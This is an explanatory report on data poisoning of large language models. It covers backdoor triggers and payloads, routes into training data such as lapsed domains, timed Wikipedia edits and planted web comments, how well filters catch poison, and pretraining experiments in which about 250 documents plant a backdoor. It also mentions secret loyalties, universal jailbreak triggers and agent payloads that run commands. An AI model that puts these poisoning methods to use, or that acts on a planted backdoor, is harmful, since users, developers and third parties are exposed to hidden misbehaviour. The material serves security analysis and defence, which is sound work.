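# Data poisoning as a route to misusing AI models, and its weight in the security of frontier AI development

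## What data poisoning is and where it can enter a model's training

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, so an outsider can tamper with a model without breaking into the company that builds it. Employees, contractors and data suppliers have other ways to poison the data.

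In one experiment, researchers from Anthropic (the company behind Claude), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute wrote documents that paired a particular phrase with gibberish, mixed them into ordinary text and trained language models on the mixture. The models continued ordinary passages sensibly but produced random words when the phrase appeared, and 250 such documents were enough to cause this. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to post them on web pages, wait for a developer to collect those pages, and hope that nothing filtered them out.

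The team chose gibberish, which does little harm, because it is easy to measure and shows up without further training. Anthropic leaves open whether the finding extends to larger models or to more dangerous behaviour.

### The basic terms

A poison document is a training text that an attacker has planted or altered. The poison count is the number of such documents, and the poison rate is their share of all training tokens, which are the words or word fragments in which a model processes text. Count and rate can give very different impressions of the same attack. The 250 gibberish documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model in the experiment. The distinction matters because an attacker must write more poison documents as training sets grow if the attack needs a fixed rate, but not if it needs a fixed count.

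The hidden behaviour in the example is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was the phrase. The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears, which in this case was to produce a stream of random words.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour. Researchers count it in different ways, so figures from two papers may not be comparable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running commands. They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They report the lower single-try rates separately. In the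 gibberish experiment, the researchers measured how random the output became instead of a success rate.

Some poisoning has no special trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that change only the answer in a training example, not the input, so that the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that make a model generally worse from backdoors, which leave its normal performance intact. The difference matters for testing because a change that reaches every user will show up if a tester asks about the right subject, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone happens on the trigger.

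The two categories overlap in practice. A trigger can be a writing style or a subject as well as a fixed phrase, so a model that slants its answers only in conversations about one politician could reasonably fit either category.

Some researchers also use "poisoning" for cases where the attacker changes the training procedure itself and hands over a doctored model. Fendley and colleagues call that model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, where the victim trains the model with their own methods and the attacker corrupts only the data.

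### How developers build a frontier model, and who can write into its data

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models disclose only an outline of their training data. Much of what outsiders know comes from public summaries that follow the common format in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each next token in a collection of documents. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. Its sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with third-party datasets and pages from OpenAI's own crawler. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources and adds specialised datasets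 from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

Anyone with a website, a public code repository or access to a comment box can write text that may end up in pretraining data, but that text must first pass through several steps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trace the path of a planted web comment and examine who controls each step. The site's owner decides whether strangers may post. The crawler and the software that reduces a page to plain text determine whether the comment survives collection. The model's developer then filters the data for language, quality and duplicates. An outsider controls none of these steps directly and so cannot be sure that a comment will reach the training data.

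Dataset hosts have a stronger position because they decide what a download contains. Even an honest host's dataset can be vulnerable. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and someone who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can replace the original page with another.

It is hard to judge from public documents how well a developer's filters would stop deliberate poisoning. In its disclosure, OpenAI mentions filtering for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information, pirated material and illegal content. It mentions no check for tampering, but the omission is weak evidence about what the company does because the disclosure format has no heading for such a check. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviewed 39 of these disclosures and found none that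 named the specific websites crawled, so outsiders cannot inspect the sources themselves.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, and the later stages of training, together called post-training, turn it into a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. These datasets are smaller and more carefully made than the web crawl used in pretraining, and are written by staff, contractors and, increasingly, other models. OpenAI mentions vendors, as well as experienced professionals who created examples of real office work. One bad contributor supplies a much larger share of the SFT data than a single web page does of the pretraining data.

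Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements and then scores the main model's answers. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model directly on the comparisons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it uses crowd workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Such a worker could poison the preference data by deliberately choosing the worse answer. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack of this kind, RankPoison, in which flipped preference labels led a model to give noticeably longer answers.

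Reinforcement learning is also used for tasks with checkable results, such as programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Most of the text used in this training is the model's own output, so influence over what it learns lies with whoever writes the tasks and scoring rules.

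Hu and colleagues assume that an outside attacker can reach only pretraining, since developers usually curate post-training data in private. That is a sensible assumption for a stranger on the web, but private curation still involves many people. NIST notes that both instruction data and human feedback may come from large numbers of participants. Data from a deployed model's users can also enter the training of later models. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on the user's settings, and Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions when a user submits feedback or otherwise permits it. Neither company's summary specifies which training stage uses this material.

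Poisoned data can also come from sources closer to the training process, namely other AI models and the developer's own employees. Models now generate a good deal of training text for other models. OpenAI, for example, names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If someone had corrupted one of those generators, its output could in principle pass the corruption on to the new model. Employees choose the data mixture, write the filters and run the training jobs, so an insider does not have to hope that a crawler collects the poisoned text, or plant a large number of poisoned examples. Insiders are also the natural suspects in scenarios where a model has a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests.

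### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want help with something the model would normally refuse, such as writing malware. The obvious design is a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, which the attacker types along with the request. NIST describes such a trigger as a universal jailbreak, since one phrase unlocks refused requests in general. The model behaves well for everyone else, including the developer's own testers. The people harmed are the malware's victims, who may never have used the model. The attacker can also sell the phrase, giving every buyer the same access.

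A second possible aim is to make a model leak information, and who is harmed depends on what leaks. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, covers attacks in which planted training examples make a model reveal other parts of its training data. The attacker extracts this material by sending the finished model many queries, which harms the people or firms whose text was in the training data. A backdoored assistant could also leak what a user has shown it, such as private documents. The attacker would have to get the trigger into the user's session, perhaps inside a file that the assistant opens, but the user would not need to know about it.

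With agents, the payload can be an action, such as running a command on the user's computer. Hu and colleagues distinguish between rare and ordinary triggers for the payload. A rare trigger never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is text that already appears in the target's own files or requests, so the victim supplies it unknowingly and the attacker does nothing further. Writing about older predictive systems, NIST calls backdoors the only known attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input. An ordinary trigger removes the need to control the input, which is why Hu and colleagues consider it more dangerous. The harm falls on the agent's user or that user's employer.

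An attacker who wants a model to make false or biased claims doesn't need a secret trigger, because a question about the subject is enough to set them off. An attacker who wants the model to favour one company over its rival, the sort of preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their test models, wants to reach as many people as possible. The potential victims are everyone who asks about the subject and the company or person that the claims disparage.

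### How poisoning differs from other attacks

Security specialists classify attacks by whether they damage a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that the system keeps doing what its owner intends, without unauthorised changes. Confidentiality means that secrets stay with the people entitled to them, and availability means that users can get useful service. Data poisoning is fundamentally an attack on integrity, even when the payload then breaches confidentiality by leaking secrets. The gibberish backdoor also attacks availability.

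NIST adds a category for generative AI called "misuse enablement", which covers attacks that get round a developer's restrictions on harmful output. It places data poisoning in this category. AISI Japan lists bypassed safeguards under other attacks but not under data poisoning. Its lists summarise published attacks, so the two organisations probably differ in coverage more than they disagree about what poisoning can do.

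Poisoning differs from most related attacks in its timing. It happens during training and changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The attacker has to commit to the poison early, possibly months before the model exists, and the developer can later examine both the data and the finished model. Anthropic argues that this order somewhat favours the defender. But the planted behaviour is carried into every copy of the model and every conversation until the developer trains it out or replaces the model.

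Prompt injection happens while a model is in use and doesn't change its weights. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a deployed model reads, and the model follows them. NIST explains that this works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Prompt injection and poisoning can also be combined. An attacker who has already planted a rare trigger through poisoning might put that trigger in a page an agent reads, without including any instructions.

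Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and someone can plant a page for them to find. AISI Japan calls this knowledge poisoning, although it involves no training. Users can easily confuse it with data poisoning, because in both cases the chatbot repeats a planted falsehood. Asking the same question with search switched off helps to tell them apart. The same page can be used in both attacks, first as a search result and later as training text.

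A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. It exploits weaknesses the model already has, whereas a poisoner creates a new one in advance. Theft of model weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the developer's own model unchanged. The thief gets a copy and can retrain it to stop refusing. AISI Japan's catalogue excludes theft through network break-ins, which it treats as a matter for conventional cybersecurity.

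### Early research

Data poisoning is older than chatbots. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds a few chosen training examples can raise the overall error rate of a support vector machine, a type of classifier then in wide use. In 2017 Gu and colleagues brought backdoors to deep neural networks by training an image classifier on pictures of stop signs with stickers added. The classifier learned to misread signs that carried the sticker. Chen and colleagues studied similar backdoors that year, and Hu and colleagues still cite that work for the definition of a backdoored model as one that behaves normally until the trigger appears. The first attacks on language models closely followed the same method, with an odd word as the trigger and a wrong label as the result. Fendley and colleagues trace much of the field's muddled vocabulary to these origins. For example, "stealthy"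 can mean that the poison is hard to detect or merely that there is little of it.

### What different kinds of evidence can tell

Measurements of web data can be used to estimate how often planted text would get through collection and filtering, but not whether it would change the model, as Graf and colleagues point out about their own estimates. Controlled experiments test for that change by adding the poison directly to the training data and observing the trained model, but they are limited by their scale. Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the text that went into GPT-6 Astra, and the largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters.

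Incidents outside the laboratory show that somebody tried data poisoning, and sometimes that it worked. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because victims don't notice a good backdoor and so don't report it. Detection tests measure whether a defender can find poison that researchers have hidden, so a good score is mainly evidence about the kinds of poison the researchers thought of. Surveys and expert assessments are the main source on motive, including whether a group capable of poisoning a frontier model would do so when a jailbreak might get it the same help the same day. Their results depend heavily on who takes part.

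## Measurements of how much planted text reaches training data

Researchers who study poisoning usually put the poison into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get it there. They found two weaknesses in how public datasets reached users at the time, one in lists of web addresses and one in copies of Wikipedia.

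### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large captioned-image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, possibly years after the maintainers made the list. In the meantime, the site's owner, or a stranger who has bought the lapsed domain, can replace an image, and the researcher who downloads it has no way to tell.

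In 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets for domains that had lapsed and were for sale. For $1,000 an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought the lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

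The team bought several of these domains to find out whether anyone still used the lists. Their server logged requests without sending back any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. To check that the attack would work without control over the captions, they swapped pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. With 1,000 swapped pictures per target, the model gave the planted label to six of ten target images.

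The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Six of the datasets now publish hashes of their images, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download program. Strict checking also discards many harmless images, because site owners often resize or re-encode pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. These findings are current to the paper's 2024 version.

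This weakness matters less for language models because archives such as Common Crawl store each page's text along with its address. Someone who buys lapsed domains could still post poisoned text on them but, like any other site owner, would have to wait for the next crawl to collect it.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in training data. However, Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and offers them complete copies instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied these copies, the copying software started on fixed dates and went through the articles in a regular order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before then would stay in the copy permanently, even if a volunteer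 soon removed it from the live site.

The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history, rather than test edits, to work out how long bad edits had survived. A planted edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverts it before the copy is made. Under pessimistic assumptions about timing, the researchers calculated that 6.5% of planted edits to English Wikipedia would avoid both problems. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison, and the figure for the most exposed was 25.3%.

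The 6.5% is the success rate of an attacker's attempted edits. People often quote it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but that is true only if the attacker tries to edit every article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and IP address bans would probably prevent this. An attacker who wants only 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 attempts at that rate, which is far more feasible, although Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice thousands of malicious edits in about a day.

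Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, took the larger reading, 6.5%, and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. They concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone (the product rounds to 0.28%). This figure assumes that the attacker tries to poison every article, and it counts all the text of a poisoned article as poison. It also depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, a newer collection for the same family of models, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, so the same multiplication gives about 0.004%. The comparison is loose, because a share of documents can differ considerably from a share of text, but it suggests that 0.27% is a poor guide to newer datasets.

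Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that volunteers catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. The 2024 version of the paper reports no change to the copying schedule.

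### Comments on other people's pages

Most web text in training data comes from ordinary pages, which have no public copying schedule. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on such a page would end up in a training set. They multiply three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the comment) × P(comment survives text extraction, given that the page accepts it) × P(page passes the filters, given that the comment survives extraction)

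The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They also measured how often planted comments survive when a program reduces a web page to plain text. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced the existing comments in saved copies of the pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. The program kept 71.9% of the replacements.

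The third factor came from the filters for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English text kept 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier (a small model that scores each page) kept 47.1% of the rest. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%. The whole calculation is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In the gibberish experiment, 250 poison documents sufficed. To get that many poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this.

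The figure of 190,000 counts pages picked at random, and only 3.4% of them, or about 6,500, would accept a comment. An attacker would therefore need to find and post on about 6,500 pages, not 190,000.

Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate implies. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let a visitor post without an account. If an attacker uses only those pages, the overall chance falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to search rises above 800,000, though the number of comments to post stays the same. The saved pages also don't show which sites have spam protection or a moderator who deletes junk. Common Crawl had already fetched every page in the sample, so the formula omits the chance that the crawler returns after the comment appears.

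The figure of 250 in the calculation is also somewhat questionable. The poison documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, whereas a planted comment has fewer than 40 words and appears on a page full of other text, so 250 such pages would contain much less poison than the 250 documents did.

Graf and colleagues also tried the same analysis on advertisements, since an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites whose owners never see the text. This route failed because Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, the team found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but generally with frames from other sites, whose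 contents the browser keeps separate from the page. The little text that did appear in the page itself came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

### What ordinary filters and rewriting remove

Developers filter web text mainly to improve its quality, and such filters may have little effect on well-written poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds based on the filters' results, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. Both results make sense if whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. The filters score each page as a whole, and one short comment changes the score very little.

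All of these numbers come from a single set of filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several sets of filters on the same text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI built to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. Much of its output looks like technical documentation. Three annotators read a sample of 322 documents and found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of them.

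The researchers rebuilt the filters behind three open collections of web text, C4, FineWeb and DCLM. Poison Fountain's text passed 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. Unfiltered web pages passed 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2% of the time, though many of them failed because they were not in English. The same planted text could therefore be about 500 times as likely to survive one developer's filters as another's. This makes it very risky to apply the 5.5% figure to a frontier company, whose filters are private.

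Most of the rejections came from a rule about how many words contain letters, not from detecting the errors, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. The team also rebuilt the filters that prepared training code for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write programs. The rebuilt filters passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the code documents that the annotators had checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

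Poison Fountain's errors have no proven effect on any model, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with poison from three published attacks that had worked. They compared each poisoned text with its clean original. Pass rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned text sometimes passed more often. Nobody designed these filters to find tampering, and the results mean that a developer can't count ordinary quality filtering as a defence against poisoning.

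Rewriting works differently. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and this can destroy a backdoor that depends on exact wording. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. They tested between 257 and 310 pages of each kind:

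| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | the repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but the paraphrase usually removed the trigger, and without it a model can't learn when to misbehave. A planted claim has no trigger, and a faithful paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning, so about two thirds of the claims survived. Rewriting therefore seems useful against backdoors that rely on an odd phrase but weak against propaganda. The test covered one model and one prompt. It didn't include backdoors whose trigger is an ordinary subject or situation, which a paraphrase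 would presumably preserve more often.

### Pages that the attacker owns

The estimate for comments leaves out attackers who publish on their own websites. These attackers don't need anyone's permission to post and can fill a whole page with poisoned text. Their main difficulty is getting a crawler to visit the site.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often planted text from real sites reaches Common Crawl. They collected addresses that anti-AI activists had disclosed on Reddit, narrowed them down to eight that were supposed to serve generated text, and searched for that text in Common Crawl's monthly archives from January to June 2026. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the eight sites. Almost all came from two crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time. Poison Fountain accounted for only 14.

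The real number for Poison Fountain may well be higher. Website owners can serve its output to crawlers from their own addresses, and because the service writes new text for every request, researchers can't find copies by searching for known passages. Still, 14 documents in six months is far fewer than 250, which suggests that putting poisoned text on a website achieves little if crawlers seldom visit.

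The researchers also traced one page into a finished dataset. Pages from a trap called Nepenthes were online in 2025, early enough to enter the published version of FineWeb. The team found 36 of these pages in the two crawls it searched, and one of them was among the more than 443 million documents in FineWeb from those crawls. The team's reconstruction of the filters had predicted that 3% would survive, or about one page in 36. One page can't confirm a rate, but it is a useful check on figures that otherwise rest on simulation.

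Governments operate on a larger scale. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the addresses of state media outlets against pages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. The outlets ranged from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT. State media supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The share can be far larger in languages with little text online, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%). In both languages, outlets under government editorial control supplied more than half of those state media pages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, also documented state-coordinated media in open training data.

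Publishing news, even slanted news, isn't data poisoning unless the publisher means to shape a model, and these outlets have human audiences. But the figures show how much text a well-funded publisher can get into training data through its own sites, without tricks or secrecy. They also suggest that speakers of smaller languages are the most likely victims of poisoning with false claims, because a modest amount of planted text could make up a noticeable share of a model's training data in such a language. The smaller Wikipedias were also often easier to poison.

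Some developers have started to screen training data for planted text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes steps to remove Russian state propaganda from the model's training data, prompted partly by a network of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its developers knew of no earlier language model whose training data was screened this way.

### Code repositories, shared datasets and contractors

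An attacker can try to get malicious code into training data by publishing a repository, offering a change to a popular project, or releasing an altered copy of a dataset that other developers use. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes these methods but does not estimate how often they would succeed. Such an estimate would require knowing how often a project's maintainers accept a malicious change and how often a model's developer collects the altered project or dataset.

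Researchers have measured only the last step, filtering. They ran Poison Fountain's code files directly through the filters, without putting them in any repository, and 93.6% passed. If developers filter code the way StarCoder2's makers did, the filters would stop very little, so any protection must come mostly from how they choose repositories.

None of these studies covers contractors or companies that sell training data. An estimate like the one for comments would need the chance that a hostile person gets hired, the chance that reviewers miss the bad examples, and the share of accepted examples that the developer uses. Outsiders can download and filter Common Crawl, but they have no comparable access to a company's rejected examples or hiring records.

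A developer could measure part of this itself. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that companies put harmless backdoors into their own training runs to learn when attacks work. A company could also ask a few trusted contractors to submit harmless but deliberately faulty examples, and count how many get past its reviewers.

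## Experiments that poison pretraining

Researchers measure the effects of poisoning by comparing a model trained on poisoned text with a similar model trained without it. Every variation needs another training run, so the models are small by commercial standards and each experiment covers only a few payloads.

### Four goals in one family of models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to trace the effects of pretraining poison through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of the text used to train OLMo. Poison documents, placed at random, made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models with SFT and DPO on clean public data. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or post-training. The poison documents were conversations between a user and an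 assistant, formatted differently from those in post-training, so the attack did not depend on guessing the developer's format.

The researchers trained separate models for four goals. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another, or get a particular fact wrong, for every user. An attack counted as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. This is a low bar, because such a difference may be too small or unreliable for an attacker to use.

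The attack that made models produce gibberish worked best. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, and without the trigger they were as fluent as clean models. The researchers used a second model to measure each response's perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted anything above 100 as gibberish. A perplexity above 100 roughly means that the second model assigned the average token a probability below 1%.

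Because this attack was so strong, the team used it to look for the lowest effective poisoning rate. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. At 0.0001%, or one token in a million, the effect was no longer clear.

The leaking backdoor made a model repeat whatever text came before the trigger, which in a deployed chatbot could include the operator's confidential instructions. Clean models also leak such text if someone asks in the right way, so an attacker could get part of the same result without poisoning anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their trigger with a hand-written request from earlier research. On the smallest model, the trigger recovered slightly less of the text than the request did. On the larger models it recovered more, and the gap widened when the attacker could try several times. The researchers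 suggest that larger models may learn planted patterns more easily.

Compliance with harmful requests did not persist. On a standard set of such requests, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones, even with the trigger. However, the trigger often made the poisoned models produce repetitive nonsense. Safety training may have overwritten the backdoor, or these lightly trained models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer for the safety classifier to flag. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a frontier model because it is able to write such an answer.

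The product and factual biases did persist. They belong with later experiments on planted claims, which reached a less clear result.

### Whether the count or the share matters

Every model in that experiment was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data always changed together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. This is the experiment in which 250 gibberish documents were enough to poison a model.

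The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

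With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size: the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, where an increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text. The 250 documents, at about 1,680 tokens each, came to 420,000 tokens, which was a very different share of each training set:

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens

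420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens

If the share had decided the outcome, the largest model would have needed 0.0035% as well, or about 5,400 documents.

The timing of the effect also supports the idea that the number of poison documents matters. The backdoor appeared between about a quarter and half of the way through training in the runs with 500 documents, and generally around or after the halfway point in the runs with 250. In both cases, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models had trained on somewhat more than 100 poison documents when their output began to break down. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. The attack's failure with 100 documents is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because those runs may have stopped just short of the point where the larger models start to learn the backdoor.

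The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this when their poisoning rates are converted into tokens. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poison tokens but not with 100,000. For Souly and colleagues, the threshold was somewhere between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The agreement is only rough because the poison texts differed in length and form.

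More clean text may fail to dilute the poison simply because it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text made little difference even when the model's size stayed the same. A 2-billion-parameter model picked up the backdoor after about as many poison documents whether it trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double.

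In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues changed the payload so that the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They took checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from them with poison added. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poison samples the model had been trained on. The results were the same whether they started a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or almost at the end, so the earlier training on clean text gave the model no protection.

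*SilentCall* (2026) later found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

It is less clear whether the number of documents is the right thing to count. Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the training set. It says an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page bigger. That assumes one long document works as well as many short ones, which the Pythia experiments give some reason to doubt.

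During training, a model processes one batch of texts at a time and adjusts its weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, up to half of its contents, the model needed more poison samples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest, as a hypothesis that needs more work, that the model needs a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned text, so 100 samples in one batch have less effect than 100 spread over many. If they are right, a long poisoned page that the model processes in a single step would have less effect than its length suggests. Concentration within batches hardly matters for poison scattered across the web, because a few hundred documents among billions of tokens will mostly fall into separate batches.

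The count does not govern every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much random poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They compared poisoned and clean models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, and defined the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

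with both perplexities measured on clean text. The damage approximately followed the power law Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate. Both C and the exponent a increased with the size of the model.

A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2 because training brings a model close to the lowest point of its error curve. The curve is almost flat there, so a small shift proportional to ε raises the error only in proportion to ε². The measured exponent was not a whole number, and Halder and colleagues show mathematically that no smooth model of this kind can produce such an exponent. Their alternative assumes that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and that any procedure that limits the influence of extreme examples must lose some information to reduce exposure to poison.

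The main point for security is that general damage, unlike a backdoor, shrinks as the poison's share of the training data shrinks, so a few hundred documents in a huge training set would do almost no such damage. A likely reason is that every ordinary sentence helps repair a model's grasp of ordinary text but doesn't correct its response to a trigger. The evidence for this contrast is limited, though, because Halder and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same within each comparison. Their runs, unlike the gibberish experiment, therefore don't separate the effect of the poison's count from that of its share.

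### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known result from Souly and colleagues concerns a nearly harmless payload, gibberish, in 72 models that they did not post-train into chatbots. But they did study how later training affects the German backdoor in Pythia.

The researchers first continued pretraining on clean text. Attack success started at almost 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They had only three such cases and drew no conclusion about the cause.

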